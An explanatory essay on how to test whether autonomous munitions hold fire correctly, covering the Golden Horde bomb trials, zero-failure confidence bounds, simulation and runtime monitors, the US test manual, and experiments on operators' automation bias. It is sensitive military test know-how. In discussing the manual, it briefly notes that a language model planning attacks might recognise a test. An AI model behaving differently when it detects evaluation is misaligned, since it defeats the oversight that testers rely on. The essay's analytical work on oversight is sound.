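A weapon can make a correct decision and still fail to act on it, as happened in a test of the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme. On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two Small Diameter Bombs fitted with radios, GPS-jammer detectors and software for sharing out targets. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies*, the bombs contacted each other and detected a jammer. Following preloaded rules, they ranked it below other targets and chose the two with the highest priority. But because of an "improper weapon software load",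 the commands to steer towards those targets never reached the navigation system, and the bombs hit a "fail-safe target location" instead.

Air & Space Forces Magazine also reported that the bombs "defaulted" to this location. Janes' *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* called the trial a partial success and described the fault as a failure to pass target updates between the bombs. According to the laboratory, the bombs did communicate, and the fault was between the software that chose the targets and the navigation system. An engineer would need to know which account is right before deciding what to repair.

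The bombs passed over the jammer and didn't hit the targets they had chosen, but neither was restraint, although both look like it. The jammer had a low priority, and the bombs might have attacked it if there had been nothing better to hit. They missed their chosen targets because of a fault, and there was no new evidence that those targets were unlawful.

The flight is better evidence of the danger that bombs won't carry out a decision the software makes in flight, as happened here. Suppose a family had walked onto the fail-safe location and the software had correctly commanded the bombs to steer elsewhere. The same fault would have blocked that command, and the bombs would have killed the family.

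A fail-safe location is still a sensible precaution, but the laboratory doesn't describe what was there, and the word "target" could mean either empty ground or a default target. A lost command leads to a harmless miss in the first case and an attack in the second.

Two more flights followed in 2021. In February, four bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight and struck several targets at coordinated times, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration*. In May, a ground station sent six bombs in flight a message to attack a new high-priority target, according to the laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). An order to cancel an attack could travel by the same route, which is encouraging for restraint. However, none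 of the three announcements mentions a run in which new information required a bomb to hold fire.

### Testing restraint safely

Testers can't aim a live weapon at a real family to see whether the weapon turns away. Each of the three main alternatives leaves part of the attack untested.

| Method | What is real | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated release | Sensors, software, weather, radio links and people on the ground | The munition's own flight, including the abort |
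| Inert munition and surrogate target | The whole flight, including the dive and the abort | The response to real people |
| Simulated objects added to the sensor data in flight | The munition's flight, computer and timing | Whether the camera would have captured the objects |

Simulated releases are well suited to testing whether the software withholds fire. An aircraft carries the munition's camera and computer but no munition. The software runs as it would in an attack, and a recorder logs any order to release. Volunteers can play the civilians as long as the aircraft keeps a safe distance.

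Testing the abort requires a real munition to dive at a target. Testers can replace the explosive with ballast of the same weight so that the munition handles normally. Remote-controlled trucks and heated mannequins can stand in for occupied vehicles and people, and a rail can move a mannequin into view at a set moment. The munition can still kill by impact, so people have to stay clear.

The mannequin also has to look like a person to the munition's sensors. If the mannequin is too cold, the munition may strike because it doesn't recognise a person, or abort because the object is unfamiliar. Before the trial, testers can use the munition's camera to film mannequins and volunteers side by side and compare the classifier's scores for each.

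The Department of Defense guidebook also recommends trying the software on stand-in aircraft, starting with a foam hobby plane, for example, and working up to a QF-16, a fighter converted into a target drone. This can reveal mistakes cheaply. But a foam plane turns differently from a munition, so a last abort time measured on the plane doesn't apply to the munition.

Every trial needs an independent way to end the flight, because a software boundary is of little use when the navigation is wrong. In December 2025, a fixed-wing drone lost its control link during a test over Salisbury Plain, a military training area in England. The accident report, *Experimental Drone Variant 4J*, attributes the drone's departure from its permitted area to a fault in the navigation module. The flight ended in a deliberate descent after confirmation that the drone was over a safe area.

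If a safety officer has to stop a munition that is about to hit a mannequin, the testers should record a false engagement. They should set this rule before the trials start, so that nobody counts the officer's intervention as a case of the munition holding fire.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends adapting test safety policies to uncrewed systems, which pose a different risk to human life from crewed ones. Removing precautions meant to protect a pilot could make trials cheaper, but people on the ground would still need just as much protection.

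### What a clean record proves

Suppose a munition completes 30 trials that require restraint, each in a different scenario, and strikes in none of them. If its false engagement rate is p, it passes any one trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

A munition with a false engagement rate of 2%, meaning it strikes one family in 50, would still have a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of passing all 30 trials.

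To find what a clean record rules out, testers can calculate the rate at which it would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a munition passes all 30 trials, the upper bound on its true failure rate is 9.5% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, the munition would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials alone can't show that.

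| Trials without a false engagement | Upper bound on the false engagement rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To find how many trials a given rate requires, testers can rearrange the formula:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a munition strikes when it should hold fire in at most 1 in 1,000 cases requires 2,995 trials without such a strike. At 10 trials a day, that would take 300 days. If no strikes occur, the upper bound on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. If the munition strikes once during the programme, the requirement rises to about 4,740 trials, provided that nobody changes the software in the meantime.

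These trials measure only false engagements, so testers also need runs with valid targets, as in the paired simulation scenarios. Pairing all 2,995 trials would require 5,990 flights.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 may also sound safer than it is. If that is the chance of falsely engaging each civilian vehicle the munition examines, and it examines 20 per mission, the chance of at least one false engagement is about 2% per mission. Over 500 missions, a commander should expect about ten with a false engagement.

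The guidebook suggests using Bayesian statistics to take account of earlier knowledge, but this makes little difference when there is little earlier knowledge. If testers begin by treating every false engagement rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after 30 clean trials there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 9.2%, which is close to the 9.5% from the other method. To get a much lower figure from the same 30 trials, they need good evidence from before the trials.

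### Why repeated runs count for less

On a test range, moving the trucks and mannequins can take longer than flying the munition again, so testers may set up 30 scenarios and fly each one 10 times. If all 300 runs finish without a failure and the testers treat them as independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1.0%.

Runs of one scenario share a background, viewing angle and clothing on the mannequin. If the software misses a dark coat against a hedge once, it will probably miss it again. The within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if all runs of a scenario give the same result. With a false engagement rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.5, a false engagement in one run raises the probability of one in another run of the same scenario to 52.5%.

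A standard formula estimates how many independent runs the results are worth, where m is the number of runs per scenario:

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The effective sample size is 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.3%, more than five times what the testers first calculated.

The formula is approximate because statisticians derived it for the precision of averages, but a simple case gives a similar answer. Suppose a fault affects some scenarios and causes a false engagement in half of their runs. Ten runs of any affected scenario will almost certainly reveal the fault. If 30 scenarios are each run ten times without a false engagement, this shows that fewer than 9.5% of scenarios are affected, so the false engagement rate is below about 4.8%.

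Flying the same scenarios more often barely helps. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, even 1,000 runs of each of the 30 scenarios would count as just under 60 independent runs. Testers would learn far more from 300 different scenarios flown once each.

Testers also can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because every run has the same result. They need other data, such as simulations in which the munition sometimes fails. Or they can measure how much time the munition has to spare after each abort and check whether this varies less within scenarios than between them.

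In the first Golden Horde flight, both bombs failed because of the same software problem, so the second failure provided little new information. The three flights released 12 bombs. Had all 12 passed a restraint test, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 22% if their results were independent. If bombs on the same flight always behaved alike, the 12 bombs would have counted as only three independent trials, and the bound would have been 63%.

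### Using simulation to reduce the number of trials

The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. It recommends running very large numbers of simplified simulations, then checking them against a small number of accurate tests, including live ones. If the results disagree, the simulation usually contains a mistake, which engineers should correct before running it again. The guidebook also advises against spending expensive tests on conditions in which the system is already known to pass easily or fail.

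Testers need to validate several parts of a simulator before they rely on it. The munition's software has to respond to simulated images as it does to real ones. Testers can fly the camera over a real scene, build a copy in the simulator, and compare the classifier's scores for the two. They also have to check how quickly the munition processes images and how tightly it can turn. According to the guidebook, some decision software works properly only at normal speed, so running a simulation faster can make it unrealistic.

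The guidebook calls for comparing the spread of simulated and flight results as well as their averages. Suppose the average delay before an abort is 1 second both in simulation and in flight, and the munition has 1.6 seconds available. If the standard deviation is 0.1 seconds in simulation but 0.4 seconds in flight, almost every simulated abort comes in time, while about 7% of aborts in flight come too late, assuming the flight delays follow a bell curve.

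Testers also have to justify the mix of conditions in the simulated missions, as they do after an automated search for failures.

Even then, testers can't just add simulated runs to the number of live trials. Suppose the munition has a false engagement rate of 0.05% in 100,000 simulated runs. The testers fly 30 live trials and simulate a copy of each, and the munition makes the same decision both times in every trial. By the zero-failure formula, the simulator could still be wrong about up to 9.5% of decisions. In the worst case, each of those errors is a strike that the simulator failed to predict, so

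real false engagement rate ≤ simulated rate + rate of disagreement

The upper bound is therefore 0.05% + 9.5%, which is no better than the 30 live trials gave without a simulator.

To improve on this, testers have to compare the simulator's predictions with the hundreds of images, classification scores and positions from each trial, as well as with the final decision. If the predictions are accurate over a wide range of distances and light, engineers have a reason to trust the simulator for conditions between the ones they tested. That reason is strong for steering, because the physics of how the munition turns is well understood, but weaker for recognition, where a small change in clothing or background may cause a sudden failure. Simulation can therefore replace many trials of whether the munition steers clear in time, but fewer trials of whether it recognises the family.

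CNAS recommends that the Department of Defense provide common, validated simulation tools, so that programmes don't each have to build their own. Shared tools would spread the cost of validation, though a mistake in one could affect every weapon tested with it.

Runtime monitors may also reduce the number of trials needed. The guidebook accepts weaker evidence about the main software if a validated monitor can stop unsafe actions. Suppose testers want to show a false engagement rate below 1 in 1,000. They could first show that the main software wrongly orders a strike less than 1% of the time, which takes 299 trials with no wrong orders. They could then show that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of those wrong orders, which requires it to catch all 29 in a test. Multiplying 1% by 10% gives 0.1% after 328 cases rather than 2,995, although the combined confidence could be as low as 90%.

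Collecting the 29 wrong orders is difficult. If the software produces them in fewer than 1% of trials, testers would need more than 2,900 trials on average. They can cause wrong orders deliberately, for example by feeding the software false classifications, but then they have to show that the monitor would catch mistakes the software makes on its own equally well. A monitor that uses the same camera as the software may miss the same things, such as a family under a canvas.

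### The American test manual

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the Department of Defense's procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing examines whether a system works in realistic military use. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples.

The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the software on the first, adjust it with the second, and share the third with testers to measure the result. Testers keep the fourth, the independent test data, from developers, and it must not contain any examples from the other three. This prevents developers from tuning a munition, even unintentionally, to recognise the particular trucks and roads in the test.

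The independent data must also include out-of-distribution examples, which differ from those used in training, and allow for erroneous inputs. For the munition, these could include fire engines, unfamiliar vehicles and corrupted images. The manual allows the independent data to be synthetic, so a set with no real recordings could comply. The set loses some of its independence whenever testers tell developers which examples the munition got wrong. According to the manual, the set should grow over time, which would help if the new examples stayed secret.

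Testing must also cover adversarial conditions, including attempts to deceive the software or corrupt its data. An opponent might try to make the munition hold fire on a launcher or strike a civilian truck, so testers need to measure both kinds of error under these conditions.

The manual requires the test strategy to include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and others suited to the mission. It also calls for measures of how often a system performs unintended tasks and how quickly it responds. A weapons programme could measure false engagements and abort delays under these provisions, but the procedures don't specifically require either. They require testers to define what counts as adequate testing and let them choose the number of trials.

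Testing continues after a system is fielded. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests, and plan how to monitor changes in the system or its surroundings. Test organisations must support ways to detect changes in the incoming data, disengage the system, and return it to an earlier version or a safer mode.

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced types of AI. It was meant to be updated when test methods for these had matured. The exclusion doesn't ban such software from weapons, but if a language model planned the munition's attacks, these procedures would not cover it, even though it might be able to recognise a test.

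The manual appears to remain in force unchanged. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, still included it in July 2026 and recorded no amendment. The exclusion therefore still applied 19 months after the manual took effect.

The 2025 guidebook, which is advice rather than a directive, goes further on testing after a system enters service, on the grounds that complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. This is realistic, given how many trials it takes to show that a failure rate is low. But if a rare failure first appears in combat, the military learns of it from a false engagement in which people may have died.

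Testers can collect some of this evidence more safely by flying the munition's camera and software over ordinary roads, without the munition, and recording every vehicle it would have attacked. If each flight passes 100 civilian vehicles, 30 flights provide 3,000 encounters. Vehicles on the same flight share the weather and the road, so even a small correlation of 0.05 between their results makes the 3,000 encounters equivalent to about 500 independent ones. That is still far more than 30 trials with mannequins, though the flights would provide little evidence about the dive or about civilians in a war zone.

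### What a software update does to earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound applies to the software version used in the trials. When developers change the software, the new version has no trials of its own, and testers need a reason to apply the earlier results to it.

Retraining a classifier is one of the hardest changes to assess. The Department of Defense manual notes that repeated training on the same data may produce different models. If developers add 1,000 images of fire engines, the new model may recognise fire engines better and lorries worse.

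Testers can keep much of the earlier evidence by replaying recorded sensor data through the old and new versions. Suppose the two versions make identical decisions on the data from 2,995 clean trials. The upper bound on the rate of changed decisions is then 0.1%. In the worst case, every changed decision is a new false engagement, so the new version's false engagement rate is below 0.1% + 0.1%, or 0.2%.

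Testers can check a software update by replaying recorded flights only if the camera is unchanged and the new version would steer the munition along the recorded path. Otherwise, they need new flights or a simulator. If the update was supposed to change some decisions, people have to review each decision that differs between the old and new versions.

For other updates, the guidebook recommends code isolation, which separates critical software from the rest so that changes to non-critical parts need less testing. A new format for maintenance reports, for example, shouldn't require thousands of flights. But the Golden Horde bombs missed even though their software selected targets as intended, because its commands did not reach the control surfaces. Developers therefore have to treat any software that carries a command to the control surfaces as critical. They should do the same for software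 that shares a processor with the classifier, because it could delay an abort.

Crews also need to check which software version is on each munition before launch, because thousands of successful trials of one version are no evidence about a munition that carries another.

After the first Golden Horde flight, the team corrected the fault and made other changes to improve performance. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the team then checked the new software in hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects real weapon hardware to simulated surroundings, before flying the bombs again. Simulating first is sensible because it can catch a repeated mistake before the team uses up another bomb. But the two flights tested different software, so statisticians can't simply combine them as repeated trials of one weapon.

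Frequent updates make a low failure rate harder to prove. If every change to a munition's decision software requires 2,995 new trials, then at 10 trials a day the software can be updated only about every ten months. Units can keep using the old version, whose trials remain valid, until the new one passes.

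## Experiments with human supervisors

Armed forces can rarely afford thousands of trials for every software version, so they may want an operator who can stop the munition. The operator becomes part of the weapon system, and testers can measure how much restraint the operator adds by counting the false engagements the operator prevents and the valid attacks the operator stops by mistake.

### Approving an attack and vetoing one

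If an operator only supervises, the munition finds a truck and dives unless the operator vetoes the attack. A munition that needs an operator's approval for every attack waits for permission to dive, and isn't an autonomous weapon by the definition used here.

The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto matters most when the operator does nothing. If the operator is busy or the link fails, a munition that needs approval lets a valid target escape, whereas a supervised munition completes its attack. An operator who approved an attack also needs a veto in case the family in the truck comes into view during the dive, because the approval covered only what the operator could see beforehand.

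Designers can combine the two by making the operator hold down a button during the dive. If the signal stops before the last abort time, the munition diverts. An opponent could stop every attack by jamming the link, so an army that expects heavy jamming is unlikely to accept this design.

### The time budget for a veto

To stop an attack, the operator has to notice a change, understand it and decide to abort. The command then has to reach the munition, and the munition has to steer away from the target. In the 10-second dive described earlier, these steps took 7.5 seconds, which might divide up as follows.

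| Step | What happens | Time (seconds) | Running total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The video arrives (1 s) and the operator sees movement in the truck (1 s) | 2 | 2 |
| Understand | The operator recognises a family | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Decide | The operator presses the abort button | 0.5 | 4 |
| Transmit | The command reaches the munition | 1 | 5 |
| Divert | The munition steers clear | 2.5 | 7.5 |

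This leaves a margin of 2.5 seconds, which small delays can use up. If the operator supervises two munitions and needs 2 extra seconds to look at the right screen, half a second remains. If the link takes 2.5 seconds in each direction instead of 1, the total rises to 10.5 seconds, and nothing the operator sees during the dive can change the result.

As with the software's abort delay, an average reaction time can hide late vetoes. If the family appears 2 seconds into the dive, the operator has 3.5 seconds to react. Operators who need 2 seconds in half of the trials and 4 seconds in the other half average 3 seconds, but half of their vetoes come too late.

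Help from software can also take time. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) describes a virtual-reality drone task in which an AI marks each object as a target or a non-target. One version marks objects instantly and is right 78% of the time, while a second is right 90% of the time but takes up to about 1.6 seconds. An operator who waited that long during the dive would have a margin of 0.9 seconds instead of 2.5.

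Some experiments on oversight give participants far more time than the munition's whole dive would. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants watched videos of drone flights in which an alarm sounded at each critical situation. The video ran for another ten seconds, and participants then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. During the munition's dive, no alarm would sound for a family that its software had failed to detect.

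### Experiments on automation bias

An operator with enough time may still accept whatever the software recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether that adviser had finished its testing and training.

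Participants changed 23% of their answers. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. Participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds could combine less time with better-hidden features, so the result doesn't show the effect of time pressure alone.

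Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the 5 practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who takes an AI's advice than about whether a competent operator would catch its errors.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They examined the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2%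 for the civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested extensively, but this made almost no difference to the civilians.

Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish this because the cadets also chose a military career, knew more about AI than the civilians, and took the survey three years later, in 2025. The cadets were students earning a little course credit and had no experience of supervising a weapon in combat.

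The same study reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups. This figure probably overstates aversion, because it counts any failure to switch after correct advice. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 1,560 rounds would have included AI advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right from the start and stayed right would then count as averse. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

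People deferred to AI far more in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The first involved 135 people, mainly university students, and the second involved 423 people online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could revise their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

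When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. The robot agreed in the other half of the trials, and participants almost always kept their answer. Across all trials, accuracy therefore fell from 72% to roughly 63% in the first experiment and from 65% to roughly 53% in the second. The robot alone would have scored about 50%, no better than chance, so participants in the second experiment did only slightly better than the robot would have done without them.

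Making the robot look and behave like a person had only small effects. Participants' uncertainty probably mattered more. Their initial confidence averaged about 55%, they couldn't look at the symbol again, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. An operator with a live picture of the truck is in a better position than these participants were, but may not be if the picture freezes.

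In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) gave 129 people 2, 5 or 10 seconds to judge whether two faces matched, then showed them an automated system's decision. People relied on the system more when they had less time. The faces disappeared when the time ran out, so participants could not check them again after seeing its decision.

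Israeli soldiers showed the opposite tendency. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 military personnel in two experiments. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. He found no automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

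These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. But a lower approval rate is useful only if people reject the wrong strikes more often than the right ones. Similarly, the extra information made people more willing to accept the aid's recommendations, which is an improvement only if those recommendations were correct.

The experiments also apply better to supervisors who must approve each attack than to those who can only veto one. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design captures people who follow wrong advice, but not people who fail to act because the system gave no alert. A supervisor with a veto is mainly at risk of the second error. For example, the munition could classify the truck as a target, raise no alarm about civilians, and dive while the supervisor is looking at something else.

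### When the machine recommends holding fire

A human supervisor can also overrule a weapon's correct recommendation to abort. For example, the munition might correctly detect the family and recommend an abort, but the operator believes the truck is full of soldiers and orders it to continue. Very few experiments test this case, and none of those described above involves an attack already under way.

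Holbrook and colleagues come closest to testing whether people accept a machine's advice to hold fire. In some trials, the participant identified people as enemies and the robot said they were civilians. Participants were more likely to change their minds in these trials than when they chose "civilian" and the robot said "enemy". This was true of both their identifications and their decisions to fire. The researchers suggest that people may be less easily swayed by bad advice to harm than by bad advice to refrain from harm. This is mildly encouraging for munitions that recommend an abort, because people seem relatively willing to accept such advice. It also means that a faulty munition could lead its operator to call off valid attacks.

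Participants kept their original answer in 42% of disagreements in the first experiment and 33% in the second. They presumably did so less often when the robot advised restraint, but some would still have fired against its advice. The robot's advice was random, so these results don't show how often people would override a machine that was usually right. In the aircraft task, an AI could likewise identify an aircraft as friendly when the participant considered it hostile. Kahn and colleagues sort their results by whether the advice was right, but do not separate advice that favoured firing from advice that favoured restraint.

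They cite a real case from 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

A designer could prevent such overrides during a dive by allowing either the operator or the software to stop an attack, but neither to restart it. This would cause more missed engagements, since a false alarm from either one would end a valid attack.

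### How to test an operator and a munition together

Testers can measure how much the operator contributes by inserting recommendations they know are wrong. Medical researchers already do this. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, clinicians in a realistic simulated ward received some unsafe treatment recommendations from an AI tool. The researchers recorded whether the clinicians rejected them or asked a senior colleague for help.

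*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The suggestion was correct for the first 10, so that the radiologists would come to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Even the very experienced readers missed most of the errors with the image in front of them. Testers of a munition should similarly let operators see it work well before it makes its first wrong recommendation.

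For a restraint test, the inserted cases should include wrong recommendations to strike, wrong recommendations to hold fire, and correct recommendations to hold fire when the situation looks hostile. Some wrong attacks should come without an alert. Testers should run the same cases with one munition and with several, and with short and long link delays. They could vary the time available as *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) did in a driving experiment, which gave 37 people 4, 8 or 12 seconds' warning to take over from an autopilot while they were busy with another task.

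Two common scores measure the operator's decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong AI recommendations that a person switches to, and under-reliance as the share of correct ones they don't switch to. It counts only cases in which the person's first decision differed from the AI's, which avoids the problem with the aversion figure for the cadets. *The extended hollowed mind* also proposes measuring how long people spend checking an AI's output. An operator with a veto has to finish this check within the time available for the veto.

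Testers also need to score what the munition finally does, because a supervisor's correct decision to stop an attack can arrive too late. In the invented results below, each arrangement goes through 100 runs that require restraint and 100 that justify an attack.

| Arrangement | False engagements | Missed engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Munition alone | 10 | 8 |
| Operator who vetoes half of all attacks at random | 5 | 54 |
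| Operator watching one munition over a fast link | 3 | 12 |
| Same operator watching four munitions over a slow link | 8 | 9 |

The random operator halves the false engagements without using any judgement, but also stops 46 valid attacks. The operator with one munition can tell wrong attacks from valid ones, stopping 7 of the 10 wrong attacks and only 4 of the 92 valid ones. With four munitions, the same operator presses the abort button in 5 of the 10 wrong attacks, but only 2 of the commands arrive in time. Counting button presses would therefore give a success rate of 50%, although the operator stops only 20% of the wrong attacks.

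Testers should also measure how well the operator performs without the software's advice. Holbrook's participants performed better before the robot gave its advice, and a comparison with the munition alone would not have shown this.

It is hard to choose how often recommendations should be wrong in a test. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators who see a wrong recommendation every few minutes in a test will probably be more alert than operators who see one a month. But tests with rare errors take longer. As with a runtime monitor, testers need 29 catches in a row to show that an operator misses fewer than 10% of wrong recommendations. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong and each run takes two minutes, that takes about 97 hours. Testers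 also need several operators, because they can learn little about the rest of the unit from 29 catches by one alert person.

### Whether supervision is a real safeguard

The argument for keeping a person in charge is that people understand things no designer put in the target profile. Almost anyone who sees furniture and bedding in a truck will think of refugees, even if the software has no category for them. The Israeli results suggest that soldiers can be wary of a machine's recommendation when civilians are at risk. The cadets' results suggest some groups resist bad advice better than others.

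Critics reply that a human supervisor may have the authority to intervene but no practical chance to do so. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure and complexity may make human oversight "more formal than meaningful". *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a pilot whose drone rapidly produces a list of targets. One is a mislabelled civilian aircraft, and the pilot misses the error in the rush. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the further worry that soldiers who can blame a machine have less reason to take care.

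Both sides can be right about different weapons. An operator who has several minutes to approve an attack, a live picture and a source of information that the munition doesn't share can catch errors that the software would repeat however often it looked. A supervisor who sees only the munition's camera feed, with the truck already marked as a target, is a much weaker check. This is the problem of overlapping evidence again, because the operator's judgement adds little if it depends on the software's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, but participants in their own experiments committed to an answer first and then abandoned it. A firmer rule would be to hold fire whenever the operator's first, unaided answer is "civilian", whatever the software then recommends.

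Referring only the doubtful cases to a person can leave many errors uncorrected. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, and on those, people working unaided were right only 19.3% of the time. One form of AI assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. These weren't military tasks, but an operator may also misread a blurred image that the munition's software misreads.

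An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, commanders' attitudes and the way an army evaluates its people also determine whether those people exercise judgement or treat it as a delay. On this view, an operator credited for the number of targets processed will approve them quickly, even with plenty of time. The Cove, an Australian Army website, carries a related complaint about decisions made in under 90 seconds. Under the time budget above, 90 seconds is ample for a veto, but published Australian doctrine sets no standard for what a commander must do in that time.

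The number of decisions also matters. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI that finds 50 a day. He worries that armies will carry out far more lawful attacks, but mistaken attacks would increase too. If review is equally careful in both cases and 2% of approved targets are wrong, the first process leads to two mistaken attacks a year and the second to 365.

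Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, conclude that close control of each action is the wrong model for highly autonomous systems. They propose that people command these systems as they command human subordinates, by setting a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk. This is more honest than claiming that a person has a veto when it can't arrive in time. But a commander who set the limits an hour earlier can't see that there is a family in the truck the munition is diving toward, so only the munition's software can decide to abort during the dive.

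## What deployed weapons and past incidents show

Armed forces have let machines make some firing decisions for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, lists the Phalanx gun that defends ships, the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and Harpy-class loitering munitions as long-standing examples. These weapons hold fire for very different reasons, and the public evidence about them is uneven.

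| Weapon | What it updates | When it holds fire or stops | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome | Where a rocket will land | The rocket will miss every defended area | Rockets that land in open ground; official interception rates |
| Sensor-fuzed munition | Heat and laser readings of the ground below | It finds no armoured vehicle in time | Combat use; the maker's figures; duds found on the ground |
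| Loitering munition with an operator | The operator's view of the target | The operator sends an abort in time | Makers' descriptions |
| Patriot in automatic mode | A track's flight path and its reply to an identification signal | The track fails the criteria for a missile, or an operator halts the engagement | Official inquiries into shootdowns |

### Iron Dome and the easier judgement

Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, shoots down short-range rockets. Its radar follows each rocket after launch, and its software repeatedly calculates where the rocket will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the battery holds fire to save an interceptor, which costs far more than the rocket.

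Suppose the first radar readings predict that a rocket will land 900 metres outside a town, with a standard deviation of 600 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, the rocket has about a 7% chance of hitting the town. A few seconds later, the estimate is 800 metres outside, with a standard deviation of 200 metres, and the chance has fallen to about 0.003%. The battery can now hold fire with some confidence, if the better estimate arrives while an interceptor could still reach the rocket.

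Judging whether a rocket will hit a defended area is much easier than judging whether to spare a person or a vehicle. Once a rocket's motor has burnt out, gravity and air resistance largely determine its path, so the software can compare the predicted point of impact with a map of defended areas that people drew beforehand. A driver, by contrast, can turn off the road, and a soldier can surrender. To spare the family in the truck, a munition has to recognise what the people in front of it are doing, and no single measurement identifies someone as a refugee.

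The consequences of a mistake also differ. A needless launch by Iron Dome usually wastes only an interceptor, so its designers can have it fire even when the chance of harm is small. A munition that attacked whenever its target was uncertain would kill civilians. Mistakes are also easier to detect with Iron Dome, because a rocket it ignores soon lands and anyone can check where it was predicted to fall. When a munition does not attack a truck, the truck drives away, and the army may never learn who was inside.

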